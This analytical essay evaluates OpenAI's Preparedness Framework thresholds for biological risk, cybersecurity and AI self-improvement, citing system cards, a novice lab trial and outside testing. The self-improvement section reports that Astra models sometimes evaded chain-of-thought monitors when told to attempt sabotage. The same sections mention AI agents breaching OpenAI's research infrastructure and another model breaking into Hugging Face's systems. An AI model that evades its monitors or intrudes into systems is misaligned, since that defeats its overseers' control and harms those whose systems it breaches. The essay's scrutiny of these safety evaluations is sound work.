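OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded the indicative score on three of the four tests. One of those results depends on how OpenAI handled refusals. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI added to its score another 16 that it had refused or only partly answered. This gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows, but it also means that a model can appear more capable because its developer trained it to refuse more. OpenAI recognises this and attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training. In Version 2, OpenAI says it will test a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and it did report results from such a variant for the Critical threshold.

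Two of the three tests that Astra passed may also be too easy to reveal differences between current models, and OpenAI is considering retiring both. Retiring them would leave Astra above the indicative score on one test and below it on another.

The four tests for the Critical threshold are newer and less settled. In each, the model must predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the indicative level on all four, coming closest on a test of viral shells (0.528 against a level of 0.600). OpenAI calls these levels preliminary and says three of them, which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to set.

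One test that OpenAI retired shows how easily such a measurement can go wrong. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told that only one would. Some versions of the model worked this out from the name of a variable in the test software. Astra itself scored zero. Yet two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that GPT-6 models had designed, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. Designing a protein that binds to a target is very different from designing a pathogen, but the score of zero was a poor guide to what these models could do with proteins.

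The four Critical tests also leave out half of the threshold, because they concern the design of something new and none checks whether a model can run the full process without a human. OpenAI included an exploratory test of this for GPT-6.2, the next release. According to system card passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), a company called Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A simulation can show whether a model plans the work correctly, but it may leave out many of the problems that real equipment and living cells cause.

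### Treating a model as High without proof

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. Its most advanced reasoning model at the time, o3, was still below it. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It also noted that attackers would still need laboratories and materials, although it didn't consider this an absolute barrier. It decided to prepare anyway, because it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Its rival Anthropic had taken a similar step a month earlier, activating new precautions when it released Claude 4, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

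A month after the announcement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its first product to be classified as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and this one was slightly more capable. OpenAI argued that improvements that may look minor individually can together move a model past the threshold. This is a good argument, because a company that compares each model only with its predecessor might never find a release that seems different enough to act on.

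The expert evidence was mixed. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the real danger was a resourceful novice who kept trying. The agent made errors that could set back someone with moderate experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars. Because the threshold is about novices, this evidence does not clearly meet it on a literal reading.

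OpenAI used the same precautionary wording when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It still treated the classification as a precaution in September 2026, when it wrote that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" about GPT-6 Astra. In November, it gave a High rating in this category to GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

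OpenAI later stated the principle more directly in cybersecurity, where it acted in August 2026 because it could not "rule out" Critical capability. Being unable to rule out a danger is slightly different from lacking definitive evidence of it, since a company could lack that evidence and still have good reason to think the danger very unlikely. In biology, OpenAI had high test scores and a trend in the wrong direction, so its position was close to "cannot rule out", though it used different words.

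Version 2 doesn't require this caution, and the options it gives the Safety Advisory Group don't include treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI could therefore stop making precautionary classifications without changing the framework.

There are good reasons to continue it. If OpenAI wrongly treats a safe model as dangerous, the main harm is that legitimate users lose some help. If it wrongly treats a dangerous model as safe, thousands of people might die. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the company for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. The harm to legitimate users is still real, though. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about a third of what the agent's reasoning filter flagged did not belong in the dangerous categories. OpenAI said it was building a program to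 give vetted researchers fuller access.

The High classification also leads to more scrutiny of the safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off that refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the safety checks on DNA orders. The versions with full safeguards consistently refused these requests. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

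The practice makes the classification less informative. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, even though Astra came 16 months later and is far more capable in general. SecureBio found no step change in biology between Astra and earlier models, but Astra scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Outsiders can't tell from a High rating whether OpenAI now believes that novices could succeed or still only suspects it.

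### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology is to test them in a laboratory. Earlier studies of AI help in biology were often tiny, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives the example of studies with 8 to 10 participants. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content.

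The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They used a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

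| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the core tasks, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance as their main measure. The difference in cell culture was just short of statistically significant in the full group and was significant among regular attenders. When the researchers later combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the rate, to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

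The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. AI models often gave wrong answers when participants had to assemble DNA, and a novice may not recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer in either group did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The trial also did not require participants to obtain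 materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would have to.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that might have welcomed a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

### What the trial implies for "measurable"

The trial's weak result is consistent with OpenAI's ratings at the time and does not prove that its High classifications were wrong. For most of the study, the strongest OpenAI model available to participants was o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. The result fits a little less well with Anthropic's extra precautions for Claude Opus 4, which was available from the start.

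The trial does weaken the claim that written tests closely track the danger. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that even GPT-4o, an older model, scored above the average human baseline on virology troubleshooting. Yet in the trial, novices with access to much better models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory work than those without access. A high test score is evidence that the model contains the knowledge, but a novice also has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out the procedure by hand.

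This error is on the safe side, since a test that indicates danger too early leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than deaths. It still matters because the criterion says "closely track", and the tests seem to track the danger only loosely. OpenAI could reply that the trial doesn't settle the question either. Version 2 doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful", and the trial's range of estimates includes a doubling of a novice's chances, which might count.

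The trial's results also went out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by the end of that year OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The trial is weak evidence of whether a novice could do better with that model, which might make fewer errors or give better guidance from photographs. OpenAI's combination of quick automated tests and occasional laboratory studies is a sensible response, but the studies will usually validate the tests on models that people have stopped using.

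A more realistic written test could narrow the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work. The new tasks are more realistic, but they measure how well an AI agent interprets data, while the High threshold depends on what a novice can do with the agent's help.

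## Cybersecurity: an old harm that counts as new because of scale

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because testers can give a model a real program and see whether it breaks in. The other criteria are harder to meet. Governments and criminals were attacking computers decades before frontier AI existed, and by the usual estimates no attack has yet caused severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

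### The two thresholds

A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against targets with reasonable defences, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker in.

There are also two routes to Critical. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given a broad goal.

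| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Reasonably hardened | Hardened |
| What the model does | Automates operations, or finds and uses relevant flaws | Exploits zero-days in many critical systems, or invents and executes new strategies |
| Harm OpenAI describes | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which could favour attackers over defenders | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems |

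OpenAI has described High capability in different ways. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) defined it as the ability to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The exploit criterion is stricter than version 2, which doesn't mention zero-days at the High level. The intrusion criterion is looser, because a model could meet it without automating the intrusion.

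### Why an old crime counts as net new

In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world and paralysed their operations. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. A state could have repeated the attack with the tools of 2021, so another attack of the same size, by a similar state and at a similar cost, would not be net new, even if the attackers used an AI model at every step.

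Cyberattacks meet the criterion that a harm be new only because OpenAI counts scale, actor and cost as part of the outcome. An attack like NotPetya would count as new if three teenagers launched it, because of the actor, or if one group launched 50 in a year, because of the scale. If OpenAI left these factors out, the harm it describes at the High threshold would not qualify, since it involves "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

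The clause matters at the Critical threshold too. Skilled teams were finding zero-days in well-defended software long before 2021, so a model that finds them does something old with fewer people and less money. Only the second way to reach the threshold, a new attack strategy, could produce a new kind of outcome. The first fits awkwardly with OpenAI's general definition of Critical, which requires a new kind of route to severe harm.

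OpenAI's later safety documents follow the clause closely. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) includes a threat model that describes AI's contribution as often "reducing human, temporal, or cost bottlenecks". OpenAI also considered whether GPT-6 Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires, both for well-funded attackers and for smaller groups. The "net new" criterion sets no minimum size of change, but the High threshold makes up for this by requiring that a model remove a bottleneck, which a model that made hacking 2% cheaper would not do.

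### Real attacks fall far short of severe harm

OpenAI's financial threshold, read literally, is at least $200 billion in damage. The White House estimated the total damage from the NotPetya cyberattack at $10 billion, according to a list of the attack's largest losses published on Zinio, a digital magazine platform. The drug company Merck lost the most, at $870 million. NotPetya's total damage would have had to be 20 times as large to reach the threshold.

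The US government called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* disputes this, counting 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998 and finding that NotPetya cost less than average. The SoBig and MyDoom attacks of 2003 and 2004 were the largest relative to the economy. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* estimates that each cost more than 0.3% of US economic output at the time. The same share today would be around $100 billion, half the framework's threshold for severe harm.

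Two modelled attacks come closer. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that an extreme attack could cost the United States up to $121.4 billion, according to Shen's *A Single Extreme Cyberattack Could Cost the U.S. More than Hurricane Katrina* (2017). The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes a simulation of "Bashe", a fictional ransomware attack that hits 600,000 businesses in 24 hours. The same page puts the loss from WannaCry, a real ransomware attack in 2017, at $4 billion, while Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites about $8 billion.

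| Attack | Estimated loss | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion to $8 billion | 2% to 4% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 5% |
| Lloyd's scenario, US losses only | Up to $121.4 billion | Up to 61% |
| "Bashe" simulation, worldwide | Almost $200 billion | Almost 100% |

These figures are rough. Many attacks have only one estimate, and the two for WannaCry differ by a factor of two. But real attacks fall so far below the framework's threshold that better estimates would not close the gap. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the combined cost of every cyber catastrophe from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion. According to *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), annual losses from such events have reached about $100 billion only once, more than 20 years ago.

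The modelled attacks also pose a problem for the "net new" criterion. Both models predate ChatGPT, so if they are evidence that a cyberattack could cause severe harm, they also suggest that attackers could have caused it without frontier AI. The most coherent position is probably that a capable state could already do this kind of damage, and that AI might let a much smaller group do it. The risk would then be new because of who could carry out the attack or what it would cost, even if the scale of the harm were not new.

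Many ordinary attacks can also reach the bar when their losses are added up. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. If AI doubled that, the extra losses would pass $200 billion in two to four years. As with the fraud example, the result depends on how many years one counts.

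OpenAI is inconsistent about whether such losses count. More "volume" of existing attacks would naturally include everyday crime, but the February 2026 threat model excludes phishing and opportunistic ransomware and covers sustained campaigns with effects such as espionage, disruption or large financial damage. In the same document, OpenAI refers to past "cybersecurity incidents involving severe harm" without naming any. By the published estimates, none reached the financial bar, so OpenAI was probably using the phrase loosely. One of OpenAI's three catastrophic scenarios for Astra is an intrusion into financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could also fall far below the bar.

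The other two scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure. The infrastructure scenario is the stronger case for severity, because an attack on a power grid or a chemical plant could kill people, and thousands of deaths would meet the threshold regardless of the financial damage. No known cyberattack has killed close to that many people. Cybersecurity still meets the criterion, which requires only a plausible threat model, but it has less historical evidence behind it than biology, where natural epidemics provide a precedent.

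### Harm at once, and repair afterwards

The fifth criterion is easier to meet. Hospitals cancelled surgeries within hours of WannaCry reaching Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya closed ports around the world. Attacks like these meet the criterion however quickly the victims recover, because the harm is immediate.

Repair matters more for severity, because it limits how large the losses can grow. Johansmeyer, who studies the economics of cyber catastrophes, calls reversibility a natural constraint on them. After Hurricane Ida, repair crews had to reach tens of thousands of places, sometimes through debris, whereas engineers can send one software fix to every affected machine.

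That argument depends on victims having something to restore. The shipping company Maersk, which lost $300 million to NotPetya, recovered in about ten days, but it relied on a backup that had survived in its Ghana office. According to an account quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff carried the drive to London by plane.

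Patches also help only the people who install them. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations had not applied the update. A zero-day flaw has no patch at first. An attack that destroys physical equipment is harder still to undo, because a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced and can't be restored from a backup.

Espionage is the main exception to the pattern of immediate harm. A victim may not notice a theft for years, and nobody can take back secrets that a rival has already read. Such a theft could qualify as irremediable, but it would be hard to show that it caused severe harm.

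### The first model treated as High

OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scores rose quickly in late 2025, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI rated that model below High but expected others to cross the threshold "in the near future". On 10 December, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Axios pointed out in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that such models could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out attacks.

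GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It was the first to reach OpenAI's mark on all three of the company's tests, which covered finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and running an entire operation in a simulated network. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

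OpenAI acknowledged that the capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills, that the consistency test covers only web applications, and that the simulated networks are tidier and less well defended than real ones. Passing all three is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, the same approach it had taken earlier in biology.

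Outside evidence supports the view that the High rating was a precaution. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the rating "a conservative deployment posture". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he wrote that the model "hits 'high'" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), since the company's announcement said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

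### The evidence that Astra is Critical

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same kind of question about the upper threshold. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. After only a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, two days before the release, it judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. This finding was firmer than its precautionary High ratings in biology.

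Astra did much better than its predecessor on several tests, the last two of which Irregular ran.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 program files function without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking into software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
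| Completing long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The expert assessments are the most direct evidence. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws in them. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It had a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. Astra can't have memorised these flaws from its training data, because nobody had published them.

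It's less clear that this meets the threshold as written. OpenAI requires success in "many" hardened critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are not many. Attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases also succeeded in Irregular's tests, but Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI doesn't explain how "fully hardened" in Irregular's results relates to "hardened" in its own threshold.

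OpenAI probably reached its conclusion by extrapolation. Developers of browsers and operating systems put great effort into security, so a model that can defeat each in less than two days could presumably defeat many less protected systems. This inference is reasonable and cautious. Outsiders can't check it in detail because OpenAI is withholding the product names and methods while the makers fix the flaws.

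### What a perfect score does to "measurable"

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspects that Astra's score was inflated because some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built an internal version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, a result that memory alone can't explain.

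Fresh questions address contamination but not saturation, which happens when a test becomes too easy to tell strong models apart. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that Astra can do at least what the test requires, but a successor could be ten times as capable and get the same score. Above that point, the test no longer tracks the potential for harm.

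OpenAI's cybersecurity tests don't stay useful for long. By September 2026, it had retired two of the three it had used for the High rating in February because models had saturated them. This doesn't disqualify cybersecurity under the "measurable" criterion, which requires only that OpenAI be able to "construct or adopt" suitable tests, and it has kept doing so.

When a model might be approaching a threshold, a saturated test can't show that the model is still safely below it, so OpenAI has to rely more on precaution. Once a model is rated Critical, there is no higher level to test for, but OpenAI could still mistake a much stronger successor for a similar model and rely on safeguards designed for the weaker one.

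Expert assessments on real software have no fixed ceiling, because the targets can always get harder, but they are slow and difficult to repeat. OpenAI responsibly reports the flaws it finds so that the software's makers can fix them, so the next model is then tested on different software. The evidence in cybersecurity is becoming more convincing but harder to compare from one model to the next.

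### Did OpenAI halt development?

Under version 2, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Its announcements in August and September 2026 describe a partial pause.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | On hold | Under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Work that met them |
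| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | A significant number of jobs, and the largest planned training run | Some Astra training and testing, and smaller runs |
| 28 August | No new assessment | Some small experimental runs | The large training run, restarted that day |
| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Some small experimental runs | Preparation for release |

OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It attributes that pause to an earlier incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, so the pause shouldn't be counted as compliance with the halt clause. The restrictions OpenAI linked to Astra's capability applied only to work that fell short of the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accurately described the company as slowing development.

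OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The clause requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls together with its finding on 7 August. On that reading, work that met the controls could continue and the rest had to stop, which matches what OpenAI reported. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to understand Astra, and OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure systems.

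The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI never published a Critical standard. An appendix to Version 2 describes controls for the High level but not for Critical, so outsiders cannot tell whether the August controls were the specification that the clause required or improvements still in progress. In February, OpenAI had applied the full High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without confirming that the model was High. It would be odd for it to be less cautious about the more dangerous level, as it would be if it argued that the clause did not yet apply in August because it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical.

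OpenAI's actions fit a permissive reading of the clause. Someone who read "halt further development" in April 2025 would probably have expected all work on the model to stop until the company had written down what Critical safeguards were. However, OpenAI reported that even the partial pause caused great expense and delayed its research, and Axios noted that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first.

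OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It released Astra before making that update.

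## AI self-improvement: a category whose harm is indirect

OpenAI's third Tracked Category covers an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one without needing people. Faster research doesn't harm people directly the way an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid does, so any harm has to come from the models it produces.

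### Why OpenAI separated it from autonomy

In 2023, OpenAI treated AI research as one part of model autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI gives self-improvement its own category because it presents a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", namely a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose severe consequences are hard to predict. OpenAI adds that its tests for self-improvement differ from those for the rest of the old category, where its threat models were not yet mature enough for tracking.

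This is the only place in version 2 where OpenAI defends a Tracked Category by naming the criteria, and it names three of the five. It mentions "severely harmful consequences" but doesn't identify any. On measurability, OpenAI says only that it has separate tests. The criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI doesn't claim that its tests do, and "hard-to-track" suggests that they might not. Perhaps OpenAI means that a model's research skill is easy to test but the results of using it are hard to foresee, in which case the tests provide little information about the harm.

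The claim of plausibility has more support. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to transform the world more than any earlier technology, because they think it will automate AI research and create a feedback loop. The first part of the pathway is therefore a mainstream idea in the field, but the loop would still have to lead to deaths or enormous losses to meet the criterion.

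Whether the risk is net new depends on the level of capability. A rich company could always hire an engineer to assist each of its researchers, so a model that does the same job mainly changes the cost. OpenAI's Critical level, however, is roughly a fivefold acceleration of research. No company could have achieved that in 2021 by hiring more people, because experiments also have to wait for computing power.

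Self-improvement also resembles some of the capabilities that OpenAI chose not to track. OpenAI says that certain Research Categories "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks, which is also a fair description of self-improvement. The best explanation for the different treatment is probably that OpenAI thought it could already set thresholds for research speed.

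### From faster research to harm

OpenAI's case for tracking self-improvement depends on a chain of four events:

1. AI systems do enough of the work to make AI research much faster.
2. New capabilities, and the risks they bring, appear more quickly.
3. OpenAI's oversight practices become "insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks".
4. Someone misuses a dangerous capability that OpenAI missed, or people lose control of the AI system.

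OpenAI describes almost all of this beside the Critical threshold, where it mentions "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself". It doesn't mention misuse there, but misuse could easily result, since a company can't guard against the misuse of a new ability it hasn't noticed.

| | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model contributes | Help with making a pathogen | A working attack | Faster AI research |
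| What has to happen next | An attacker releases the pathogen | An attacker, or the model, launches the attack | Developers build further models, oversight fails, and a person or model then does harm |
| What causes the damage | The disease | The disrupted systems | Whatever the later models can do |

A longer chain of events between a capability and the harm it causes gives OpenAI more chances to intervene, but the chain is also harder to test. A biologist can check whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct, whereas nobody can run a comparable check on whether a company's oversight will fail when research moves five times as fast.

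Some evidence supports the first step in the chain. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that OpenAI's rival Anthropic was improving its benchmark results on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted a large part of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

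OpenAI's own releases provide the evidence that oversight is falling behind. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

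These were mostly tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. A model could also become harder to monitor if research were slow, but OpenAI would then have longer to find another way to monitor it before the next model arrived.

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

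The main argument against the chain is that AI can speed up safety research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. If safety research speeds up as much as everything else, oversight needn't fall behind. But OpenAI is not willing to rely on this and writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

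That caution seems right, because some safety work can't go much faster. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took a summer, and its results came out six months after it ended. If a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, six generations would appear in those six months alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried enough to want the whole industry to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he also called for mandatory safety rules.

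### Is the harm severe, and is it irremediable?

The severity criterion requires a threat model "within the capability area". Read strictly, the criterion excludes self-improvement, because any deaths would come from other abilities, such as skill in designing pathogens.

A looser reading also counts harm from the capabilities that faster research would bring. Self-improvement then passes easily, because those capabilities could pose any of the dangers OpenAI worries about. But a model's skill at programming or mathematics could pass too, since both help with AI research.

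The looser reading also raises the question of why OpenAI should track self-improvement separately. If faster research produces a model that can design pathogens, OpenAI's biological thresholds will already apply to it. One answer is that the other thresholds cover only dangers OpenAI has anticipated. Another is that they work only if testing keeps up with the models. A third is that loss of human control, the one harm OpenAI specifically mentions, has no Tracked Category of its own. These are good reasons to track self-improvement, but they concern weaknesses in the rest of the framework more than any severe harm within the category.

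The harm is hard to describe as "immediately felt", since one of OpenAI's signs of Critical capability takes several months to appear. A later cyberattack might cause damage within minutes, but that immediate harm belongs in another category. The case for meeting the criterion therefore depends on the harm being irremediable, and OpenAI calls the risk only "potentially" irremediable, a qualification that the criterion doesn't include.

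A company can stop an acceleration, at least in its early stages. On 20 July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's cybersecurity capability.

The August restrictions also show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. In the week after OpenAI imposed them, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Its researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, whose larger share offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive. It could presumably prevent that by restricting all its models together,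 but with much greater drawbacks.

An acceleration would become irremediable if people lost the ability to shut the systems down. It might also become irremediable if a thief copied the model, or if rivals were moving so fast that one company's pause made no difference. Nobody knows how much warning there would be, which is a strong reason to prepare early. But the case is weaker than it is for an epidemic, where a biologist can explain why no available vaccine or quarantine would work in time.

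### What counts as High and Critical

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model's impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The model can fully automate AI research and development, as shown by either of two signs: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
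| Comparison | The same researchers in 2024 | For the second sign, equivalent progress in 2024 |
| What OpenAI requires | Security controls that meet its High standard | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

The High threshold is unusual because it concerns the model's impact on one company, OpenAI. A biology test gives much the same result wherever someone runs it, but a research model's impact depends on the skill of OpenAI's researchers, their computing power and how often they use the model, as well as on the model's own ability. If they used a very capable model badly, its impact could remain below the threshold.

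OpenAI compares this impact with 2024 rather than with 2021, the baseline it uses for biology. Researchers already had AI coding assistants by 2024, so the benefits of those early tools don't count towards the threshold. OpenAI doesn't explain its choice, but a fixed year makes gradual gains easier to notice, as it does in biology. If each new model made researchers 10% more productive than the last one did, eight releases would more than double their productivity, even though no single release would look dramatic. The comparison will become harder over time because researchers who joined OpenAI after 2024 have no record there from that year.

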